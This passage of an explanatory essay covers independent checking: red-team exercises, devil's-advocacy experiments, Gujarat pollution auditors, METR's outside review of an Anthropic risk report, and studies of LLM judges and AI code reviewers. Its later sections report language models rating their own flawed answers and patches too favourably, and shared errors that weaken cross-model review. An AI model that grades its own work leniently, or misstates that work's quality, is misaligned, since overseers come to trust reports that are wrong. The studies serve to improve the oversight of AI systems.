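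The number of ships lost is less certain, because Van Riper's report describes two sets of losses for the same attack. An expert, a retired naval officer, judged that the attack had destroyed major warships and amphibious ships. The controllers counted four ships destroyed, none of either kind. Van Riper wrote that they had worked backwards from the fewest ships the American side needed to continue. The expert later took one cruiser off his own list after learning of a fault in the simulation. The familiar account, in which the sunken ships were refloated, leaves out this dispute.

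Restarting the game was defensible, because thousands of troops were waiting and ending it in the first week would have wasted most of what the exercise could teach. Kernan said the opposing force was "free-thinking" but constrained by the need to accomplish certain things, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. The mistake was to treat the results after the restart as evidence that the new ideas worked. Van Riper reached much the same conclusion, that the command could present the exercise only as training.

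B. B. Bell, who commanded the American side, told Zenko that everyone had learned from the defeat. He estimates that he later set up at least 20 red teams in Europe and Korea.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Nobody can rerun either episode with a different panel or a more patient sponsor, but psychologists have tested appointed critics on a much smaller scale by assigning them to some decision-makers and not to others.

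*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) is a meta-analysis of experiments that compared three ways of advising people who had a decision or forecast to make. In the expert approach, participants received a recommended plan. In devil's advocacy, they also received a critique of the plan. In dialectical inquiry, they received a second plan built on opposite assumptions. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions and forecasts than the expert approach, which suggests that a critic can be useful without having a better plan. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear.

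Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, tested whether it matters if critics believe what they argue. Some groups faced a dissenter who appeared sincere, and others faced someone told to play devil's advocate. Groups with an assigned advocate either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it was the opposite of what the advocate was arguing, or knew that it was the same. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than the advocate did in any of these three conditions.

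The last version is the most informative because the advocate believed the argument and the group knew it. The remaining difference was that someone had asked the advocate to make it. A plausible explanation is that people feel less need to answer a critic who is playing a part, since the critic isn't asking to be persuaded.

The two results are compatible. Schwenk compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth and colleagues compared one with a sincere critic, so an appointed critic could be better than none but worse than a sincere one. But the second experiment measured how well people came up with solutions, and an organisation may care more about whether a critic catches a fatal flaw. A written critique that identifies the flaw may work just as well even if the critic was assigned to write it.

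An organisation cannot order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can look for people who already do, as Kernan did when he chose Van Riper. The panel on Soviet objectives was probably sincere too, but the Senate committee objected to its members' shared conviction. A sincere critic is harder to dismiss but can still be wrong, and therefore needs a capable opponent. The agencies failed to provide one when they sent junior staff to the debates.

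### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on what makes outside checkers honest comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant with high pollution potential hired and paid a private auditor to measure its pollution and send the results to the regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, probably less than proper measurements would have cost, so some auditors may not have taken them all.

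The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
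- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

Toward the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges take repeat measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but in the repeat measurements 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements, a concentration just below the limit that honest measurement error would not produce.

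Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The fall was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, perhaps because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few plants with extreme readings strongly influenced the average, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, but the size of the fall in pollution is much less certain than the change in the auditors' honesty.

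The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all four. There were too few plants to test the changes separately, and some would probably fail alone. A higher fee would not help much if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment would not help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But everyone in the treatment group got the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

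The results were not simply due to the new system attracting better auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. The two systems differed in who chose and paid the auditor, and in whether anyone would check the auditor's work.

Repeating a measurement is easy for smoke and waste water but much harder for a forecast of Soviet intentions, because a second panel can only offer another opinion.

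### An outside review of an AI developer's risk report

AI developers now publish assessments of the risks from their own models, and a few have let outsiders examine those assessments. In May 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

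Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR also used some it had received for an earlier one, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). For that earlier review, METR had seen an unredacted version of a different assessment and discussed what Anthropic planned to leave out of the public version. Such access matters because readers of the public text can't tell whether a missing passage would have changed the conclusion.

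METR agreed with the conclusion of the February report but not with the case for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a "no" in its summary. In a survey of 20 people, such a mistake would change the result by five percentage points. METR also objected that Anthropic had not considered the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

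METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR's tests served much the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat, since they provided evidence that did not come from the company under review. The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, because a developer could automate some of its research without announcing it.

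METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's risk report. The original covers the report as METR first received it, and the updated version accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original. This keeps the report's mistakes on record, whereas a reader who saw only the corrected report might think the first draft had been sound. Even the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

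A reviewer in this position still depends on the developer for much of its evidence, and a developer that dislikes a review can share less next time. This risk could make reviewers gentler, although METR's criticism here was blunt. METR has also made its own assessment instead of responding to a developer's. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR reports that they had no editorial control. It also says that, except where noted, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR has less reason than the companies to hide bad news.

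Outside review of this kind remains optional. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

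## Language models grading their own answers

Outside reviewers like METR can examine only a small part of what AI models produce, so developers often have large language models grade the rest. A model used this way is called an *LLM judge*. A developer may have it pick the better of two answers, give an answer a mark out of ten, or check which items on a list an answer satisfies. Developers use the verdicts to rank models, train new ones and control quality. Sometimes the judge is the same model that wrote the answer.

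In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models used as judges are biased towards their own text, a tendency usually called *self-preference*. They had models compare summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries, and models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Those models are now several generations old, and the finding matters today mainly because it led other researchers to ask how much of the preference was bias.

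### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

If a strong model solves 90 of 100 maths problems and a weaker one solves 50, the strong model should usually vote for its own answers when it judges both sets. A high share of votes for itself is evidence of bias only if it exceeds the share an accurate judge would give its answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express this as a formula. It requires *ground truth*, an independent record of which answer is better. This can come from an answer key, a program that tests code or, less reliably, a majority vote of other models. *Accuracy* here means the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. *Unearned credit* is the probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. *Unrecognised merit* is the probability that it votes against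 its own answer when that answer is better. Then

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognised merit

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the judge votes for it 90% of the time when it is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. Its unearned credit is 0.4 and its unrecognised merit is 0.1, so its bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.10. This is the difference between the 70% of comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer and the 60% in which that answer is better.

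The two kinds of error can cancel out. If this judge voted for its own better answers only 73% of the time, its bias would fall to zero, although it would be wrong more often. Researchers therefore often look at unearned credit alone.

But unearned credit can also be misleading. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones and simply guesses will vote for its own worse answers half the time, so its unearned credit is 0.5 even though it has no preference for its own work. Judges are especially likely to guess on these questions, because a model that got a question wrong will often struggle to grade the answers to it.

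### Comparing equally wrong answers

To separate guessing from self-preference, Roytburg's team measured how often a judge votes for a wrong answer that it did not write. For maths problems that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, the researchers recorded the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer over the reference answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and recorded the probability again. The difference between the two is their estimate of self-preference. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer 40% of the time and for the other model's 35% of the time, its estimated self-preference is 5 percentage points instead of 40.

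They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using nine datasets and 16 models, and most of the apparent bias disappeared. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, chose its own inferior answers to general instructions 49.8% of the time and other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, so it was probably choosing at random.

Roytburg and colleagues give 89.6% as their main result but describe it in two incompatible ways. The abstract describes it as the share of self-preference covered by the results that stay statistically significant, while the introduction describes it as the average share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty. The detailed results support the introduction. The paper lists the percentage fall in unearned credit for 54 combinations of judge and dataset, and the average over the 50 that don't involve news summaries is 89.55%.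 On average, about a tenth of the unearned credit remains after the control.

This average makes the bias look rarer than it is. Some of the reductions exceed 100% because some judges voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for their own. These cases offset the judges with a clear bias. In 28 of the 54 combinations, the remaining self-preference was statistically significant. Across those 28, judges voted for their own inferior answers about 10 percentage points more often than for other models', and 23 points in the worst case.

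Larger models often showed more self-preference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it rose steadily across five Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points in the smallest to 19.3 in the largest. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between their own answers and others of about equal quality. Several models that were good at telling strong answers from weak ones still clearly favoured their own, so developers can't assume that the most capable judge is the fairest.

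The control is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad. On news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seemed biased against their own inferior summaries by 18 to 23 points, the opposite of the 2024 finding. But the researchers compared GPT-4's summaries with those of later models such as DeepSeek-V3, which may have written better ones. For maths, code and general knowledge, they also ran a stricter version of the control that used only answers with the same error as the judge's. The results were broadly similar, though less precise.

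### Checklists and medical questions

Later studies still find self-preference, even where a program can check the answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), 12 models checked answers against lists of specific requirements, which were either instructions such as "no commas" or tests that a piece of code had to pass. The researchers divided each judge's false-positive rate on its own failures by its rate on the failures of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

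On the code tests, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. It was about 20 for GPT-5, with a 95% interval of 17 to 25. On the simpler instructions, 11 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically significant, and the larger was 1.30.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that rarely passes other models' failures can have a very high ratio without passing most of its own. If it passed 2% of theirs and 40% of its own, the ratio would be 20.

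Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues compared answers that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15. However, they measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all 12 judges, which would not reveal a blind spot specific to GPT-5. GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when answering and when judging, like the programmer who misread the free-delivery rule. That would be a shared error rather than favouritism, but a developer who relied on the verdict would ship faulty code in either case.

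The size of the bias depends on the judge. On a medical checklist with more subjective items, GPT-5 scored itself almost 5 points higher out of 100 than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored itself nearly 11 points higher. Two Llama models judged their own failures more harshly than those of other models.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers with authorship hidden. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the seven other models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. Answer quality cancels out because all the judges ranked the same text.

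All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. How often a judge ranked itself above its rivals did not reliably indicate the size of its bias. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the outside judges also ranked its answers highly, so its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in just 18.8% of comparisons but still ranked it higher than the outside judges did.

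Raw scores were also misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than outside judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. A strict judge can mark down its own answers and still rank them higher if it marks down other models' answers more.

Hiding the names made little difference. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The judges must therefore have been responding mostly to the answers themselves. A model that tends to write long, cautious answers may also give such answers high marks, whoever wrote them, and so favour its own work without recognising it.

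### Judging choices instead of prose

If judges respond to how an answer is written, self-preference should shrink when all answers draw on the same sentences. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, set this up in a story-planning task. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story elements. All ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

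Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores, but some models made better selections and some judges gave higher scores overall. After adjusting for both, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, and 0.18 points when they included them. Another analysis, which kept all ten judges but let the bias vary between them, found no significant average effect, although individual judges differed widely.

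A simple classifier could still identify which model had made the selections 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Each model had also picked the elements it judged most useful, so a general preference for its own choices should have raised its scores. The result suggests that the bias comes more from wording or reasoning than from such a preference, though choosing story elements is very different from answering a doctor's question.

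### The same code in a fresh conversation

A model's preference for its own style matters most when it compares its work with work from other sources. When it ranks only its own ideas, the more serious problem is that it is especially lenient towards the worst ones.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested for this by having models rate identical work in different positions in a conversation. The work included patches, small changes to a program meant to fix a reported bug. A set of tests showed whether each patch worked, and the model rated its correctness in one of three ways:

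- In a *fresh context*, a new conversation in which the user supplies the patch.
- In the *same turn*, as part of the response in which the model writes the patch.
- In the *next turn*, after a conversation in which the patch appears as the model's previous response.

*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models and found the bias in all of them, though not on every task. They also found it when models rated how risky their own actions had been.

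They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the next turn. Given 100 random pairs of one passing and one failing patch, GPT-5 would put about one pair in the wrong order in a fresh context, 11 in the same turn and eight in the next turn. The AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing patches.

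Across the models, the bias was strongest when a model rated a patch it had actually written. The layout of the conversation cannot explain the bias by itself, because Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in a conversation arranged to make them look like Claude's own work. A developer who tests a judge only on other models' work could therefore overestimate how well it will grade its own.

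The result resembles the experiment in which people judged their own arguments under a stranger's name, except that the models weren't given a false reminder of their earlier answers. But the patches may have been unusually easy to judge, since an AUROC of 0.99 leaves almost no errors. The three figures also come from one model and single patches, so they don't show how large the effect would be after hours of work on a project.

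### Telling the judge who wrote it

Telling models who wrote a patch affected their ratings much less than the patch's place in the conversation did. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues either told models that the patch was their own, told them that another model had written it, or didn't mention its origin. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

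In a second experiment with the story selections, Chae and colleagues labelled each one as either the judge's own or another language model's, and the label was false half the time. Judges rated the same selection 0.43 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale when it was labelled as their own. The selection's true source had no detectable effect.

The two results are compatible, because 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of Chae's scale and half a point is 5% of Khullar's. Chae's team stress that a label can change a score at all, while Khullar's team compare the label's effect with the much larger effect of the conversation. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Judges rated proposals labelled as their own as more novel but slightly less feasible.

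Six of the ten judges gave work higher scores when it was labelled "own" than when it was unlabelled, and lower scores when it was labelled "another language model". A developer who tells a judge that another model wrote the work, hoping for a stricter review, may therefore get scores that are too low.

In the medical study, showing the model names slightly reduced self-preference. One possible reason is that each answer was labelled with a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" instead of "your own", and a judge can use that label to favour its own answer only if it can identify itself by name.

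### Precautions

Developers can start by moving the work into a fresh context and leaving out who wrote it. This takes little more than having the model read the text again, and in GPT-5's case it removed most of the ranking errors. It doesn't remove a preference for familiar writing or a misunderstanding that the model would repeat. The medical judges ranked unlabelled answers in a fresh context and still favoured their own.

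Asking the judge to think for longer is less dependable. Khullar and colleagues varied how much one model could reason before answering and saw no consistent change in self-attribution bias. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reduce self-preference on simple instructions. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered self-preference for some models and raised it for others.

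Judging one quality at a time may reduce self-preference when a judge compares two answers. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers separately on qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and report that this cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. But Ansari and colleagues found almost the same bias with a list of criteria (1.22 places) as without one (1.26 places). Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference when judges checked one answer against a list than when they chose between two.

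Using a different model as the judge stops a model from grading its own answers, but the judge may not be independent enough if it shares the first model's errors. In Pombal's tests, a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

The most reliable precaution is to check answers against ground truth wherever it exists. A short program can count the commas in an answer or run the tests on a patch, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote them. Medical advice has no such test, so doctors have to check at least a sample of the grades. The doctors in Ansari's study haven't finished their review, so it isn't yet known whether they will agree with GPT-5.6 Sol's ranking of its own answers or with the other judges' ranking, which was almost three places lower.

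## A second model as the reviewer

A developer who doubts a model's evaluation of its own work can have another company's model review the work, but this helps much less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Some critical systems run several programs that separate teams wrote from one specification, and use the majority's answer. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such failures are independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a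 million random inputs. Most versions almost never failed, but two or more, and sometimes as many as eight, failed together on over 1,200 inputs, far more often than independence predicts.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that programmers working independently still make mistakes on the same hard parts. Language models could do the same, and they also learn from much of the same text.

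### The effective number of judges

The *effective number of judges* is the number of fully independent judges who would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* between pairs, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes don't predict another's, and 1 means that they are always wrong on the same items. The formula comes from averaging the judges' errors. If each judge's error has a variance of 1, the average of *k* independent errors has a variance of 1/*k*. When every pair has correlation *r*, the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)/*k*, and the effective number of judges is the size of the independent panel that would give the same variance. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges reduce the variance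 no more than two independent judges would.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent judges. Five models were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more with the same average correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

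All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9%). With independent errors, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about once in 5,000 times.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and its best member alone on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a developer can't just use the best member, because identifying it requires the correct answers.

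Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of unclear sentences, but the effective number was still only 2.67 among the 179 pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 when the models chose the better of two answers, a task closer to ordinary judging. Panels of ten people had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, though this comparison favours people because their own majority defined the correct label.

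None of these tasks was code review, and several of the models are now old, so developers should measure the correlation for their own reviewers and work instead of using the figure of 2.18.

### Errors shared across developers

Choosing judges from different companies lowers the correlation only slightly. In Kohli's panel, pairs of models from the same developer had an average correlation 0.047 higher than pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60).

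In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in many more models. They took multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong option, so agreement on right answers was not counted. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

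More accurate models shared more errors, even after adjusting for whether they had the same developer. On the first leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 points more agreement on wrong answers, while having the same developer added about 2. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer who used one to check the other would have learned almost nothing. Kim and colleagues found no public statement that the two models are related.

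Goel and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of similarity, which adjusts for how often two models would agree given their accuracy alone and compares the probabilities they assign to every option instead of only their final choices. The researchers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

The random baseline probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and students would also tend to choose the most tempting one. Mistakes in the answer key may also partly explain why more accurate models appear to agree more often on wrong answers. If the key is wrong, the best models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong for it. Neither point makes a second model more useful for checking a question with one very tempting wrong answer.

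Kim and colleagues also had the best model from each company grade the others, using its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had given the same ones.

### Which errors a different reviewer finds

A code reviewer has to notice a fault that nobody has pointed out, so agreement on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to code review. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* on 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude, either in the conversation that had produced the work or in a fresh one, and three models from other companies.

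| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, same conversation, second pass | 23% | 21% |
| Claude, fresh conversation | 27% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |

The reviewers in the last four rows saw only the work, not the original request. On a score combining the two columns, only the second pass in the same conversation differed significantly from a fresh review by Claude, and it scored worse. A fresh conversation made little difference here, although it had removed most of GPT-5's errors in ranking its own patches.

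In the first run, a fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 57%. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64, or 43%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces of work that allowed the comparison, the mixed pair found 4 percentage points more, with a 95% interval from 2 points fewer to 10 more. So the mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may have come mostly from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

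The mixed pair's reviews also overlapped more than chance would predict. One reviewer found 56 of the 150 errors and the other found 64, and 35 of those errors were found by both. If the reviews had been independent, they would have shared about 24.

These figures are shaky. Song has no raw output for the Claude reviews, and excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The program that matched findings to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so Claude may have found more errors than its score shows. Claude's results also varied widely across its three fresh runs, in which it found 56, 37 and 29 errors.

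A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. The outside reviewers sometimes reported that a real tool or feature didn't exist, apparently because they had no information about it. By a rough keyword count, such reports made up 136 of their 1,995 findings that matched no planted error.

### The reviewer's skill

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 recent programming-contest problems of medium or high difficulty. Each model then reviewed both its own drafts and the other's, which helps separate the effect of using a different model as the reviewer from the effect of using a better one. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and it had to return either the original program or a corrected version. The returned program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

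| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 benefited a lot from reviewing its own drafts, repairing 21 and breaking 6 that had worked. Claude did not benefit from self-review, because it repaired 3 of its drafts and broke 3. When the models reviewed each other's drafts, Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's and broke 5, but GPT-5.5 repaired only 3 of Claude's and broke 13.

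The final pass rate depended more on which model reviewed the draft than on which model wrote it. It was 90 to 91% after a review by Claude and 83 to 85% after one by GPT-5.5, regardless of the writer. This is consistent with reviewers partly solving the problem again and replacing the draft with their own solution. A review would then move the work towards the reviewer's own level, improving a weaker writer's draft but making a stronger writer's draft worse.

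GPT-5.5's success in reviewing itself fits this account if its first drafts were hasty. It took 39 seconds to write a solution and 68 seconds including the self-review, while Claude took 86 seconds to write a solution. The self-review may have helped mainly by giving GPT-5.5 more time to think, which Claude had already used on its first draft. Some of the repairs may also have been trivial. In one case Xiang and colleagues describe, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had kept the grader from reading the program.

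The instructions probably made the harm worse, because the reviewer had to produce a whole program even when the draft needed no change. A reviewer that could approve the draft as it stood would have had fewer chances to break working code. But it would have to recognise working code, and a higher pass rate after rewriting doesn't show that a model can do that.

### Telling right code from wrong

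Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this ability directly. Ten models had attempted requested changes to real Python projects, and hidden tests from the projects' developers had determined which changes were correct. For each model, the researchers paired each of 109 wrong changes with a correct change by the same model for the same request. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 changes without knowing which model had written each one. They could run the code and write their own tests.

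Reviewers were right 53% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Their mistakes differed greatly, as these five show.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 9% |

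The seven lenient reviewers (Claude, GLM and Kimi models) accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong changes. The three strict reviewers, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct changes. GPT-6 Astra caught the most wrong changes, about 60%, but it rejected correct ones almost as often, so its rejections were hardly any evidence that a change was wrong. A developer who counted only the wrong changes caught would have picked it as the best reviewer.

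Even Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten at telling correct changes from wrong ones, would be a poor gatekeeper. If 20 of every 100 changes were wrong, it would reject about five of the wrong changes and six of the correct ones at the rates in the table. Among the changes it accepted, 17% would still be wrong, down from 20%.

These cases were difficult because the models that wrote the wrong changes had already submitted them as finished, usually after running their own tests, so most of the mistakes that a model easily notices were gone. The 53% therefore means that a review by a similar model adds little after the writer has checked its own work, which is when many developers would ask for one. It doesn't mean that models can't find bugs.

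### Tests that repeat a misreading

The contest reviewers might still have made mistakes if they had been able to run code. The BOBA reviewers could run code, and they ran their own tests in at least 94% of reviews. Depending on the reviewer, only 2 to 13% of the sets of tests failed the wrong change and passed its correct twin.

A model that misreads a request may write a test that confirms the error, as the programmer did with the free-delivery rule. A model's tests can also require behavior that nobody asked for. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from the request alone, the human developers' correct code passed only 30 to 56% of the test sets.

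The strict reviewers were more lenient with their own work, and shared readings of the request may also explain this. Each of the three OpenAI models accepted 68 to 82% of its own wrong changes but only 37 to 52% of the other models'. Each also rejected 14 to 34% of its own correct changes, compared with 45 to 61% of the other models'. If a request leaves a detail open, a model may settle it the same way when it writes and when it reviews, and then treat another model's choice as a mistake. The models may instead favor familiar code, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

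More careful reviewing does help. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review the same 90 patches to Django, a framework for building websites, at three settings for how much work the model does before answering. All 90 patches passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but by the researchers' corrected labels, 35 were correct and 55 were wrong. The table gives the share of wrong patches that each model accepted.

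| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

Opus and Sonnet rejected fewer than 10% of the correct patches at every setting, and Haiku rejected 6 to 20%. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses only for Opus, so the results for Sonnet and Haiku are more tentative. Haiku at high effort came close to Opus at medium effort for about a twelfth of the cost.

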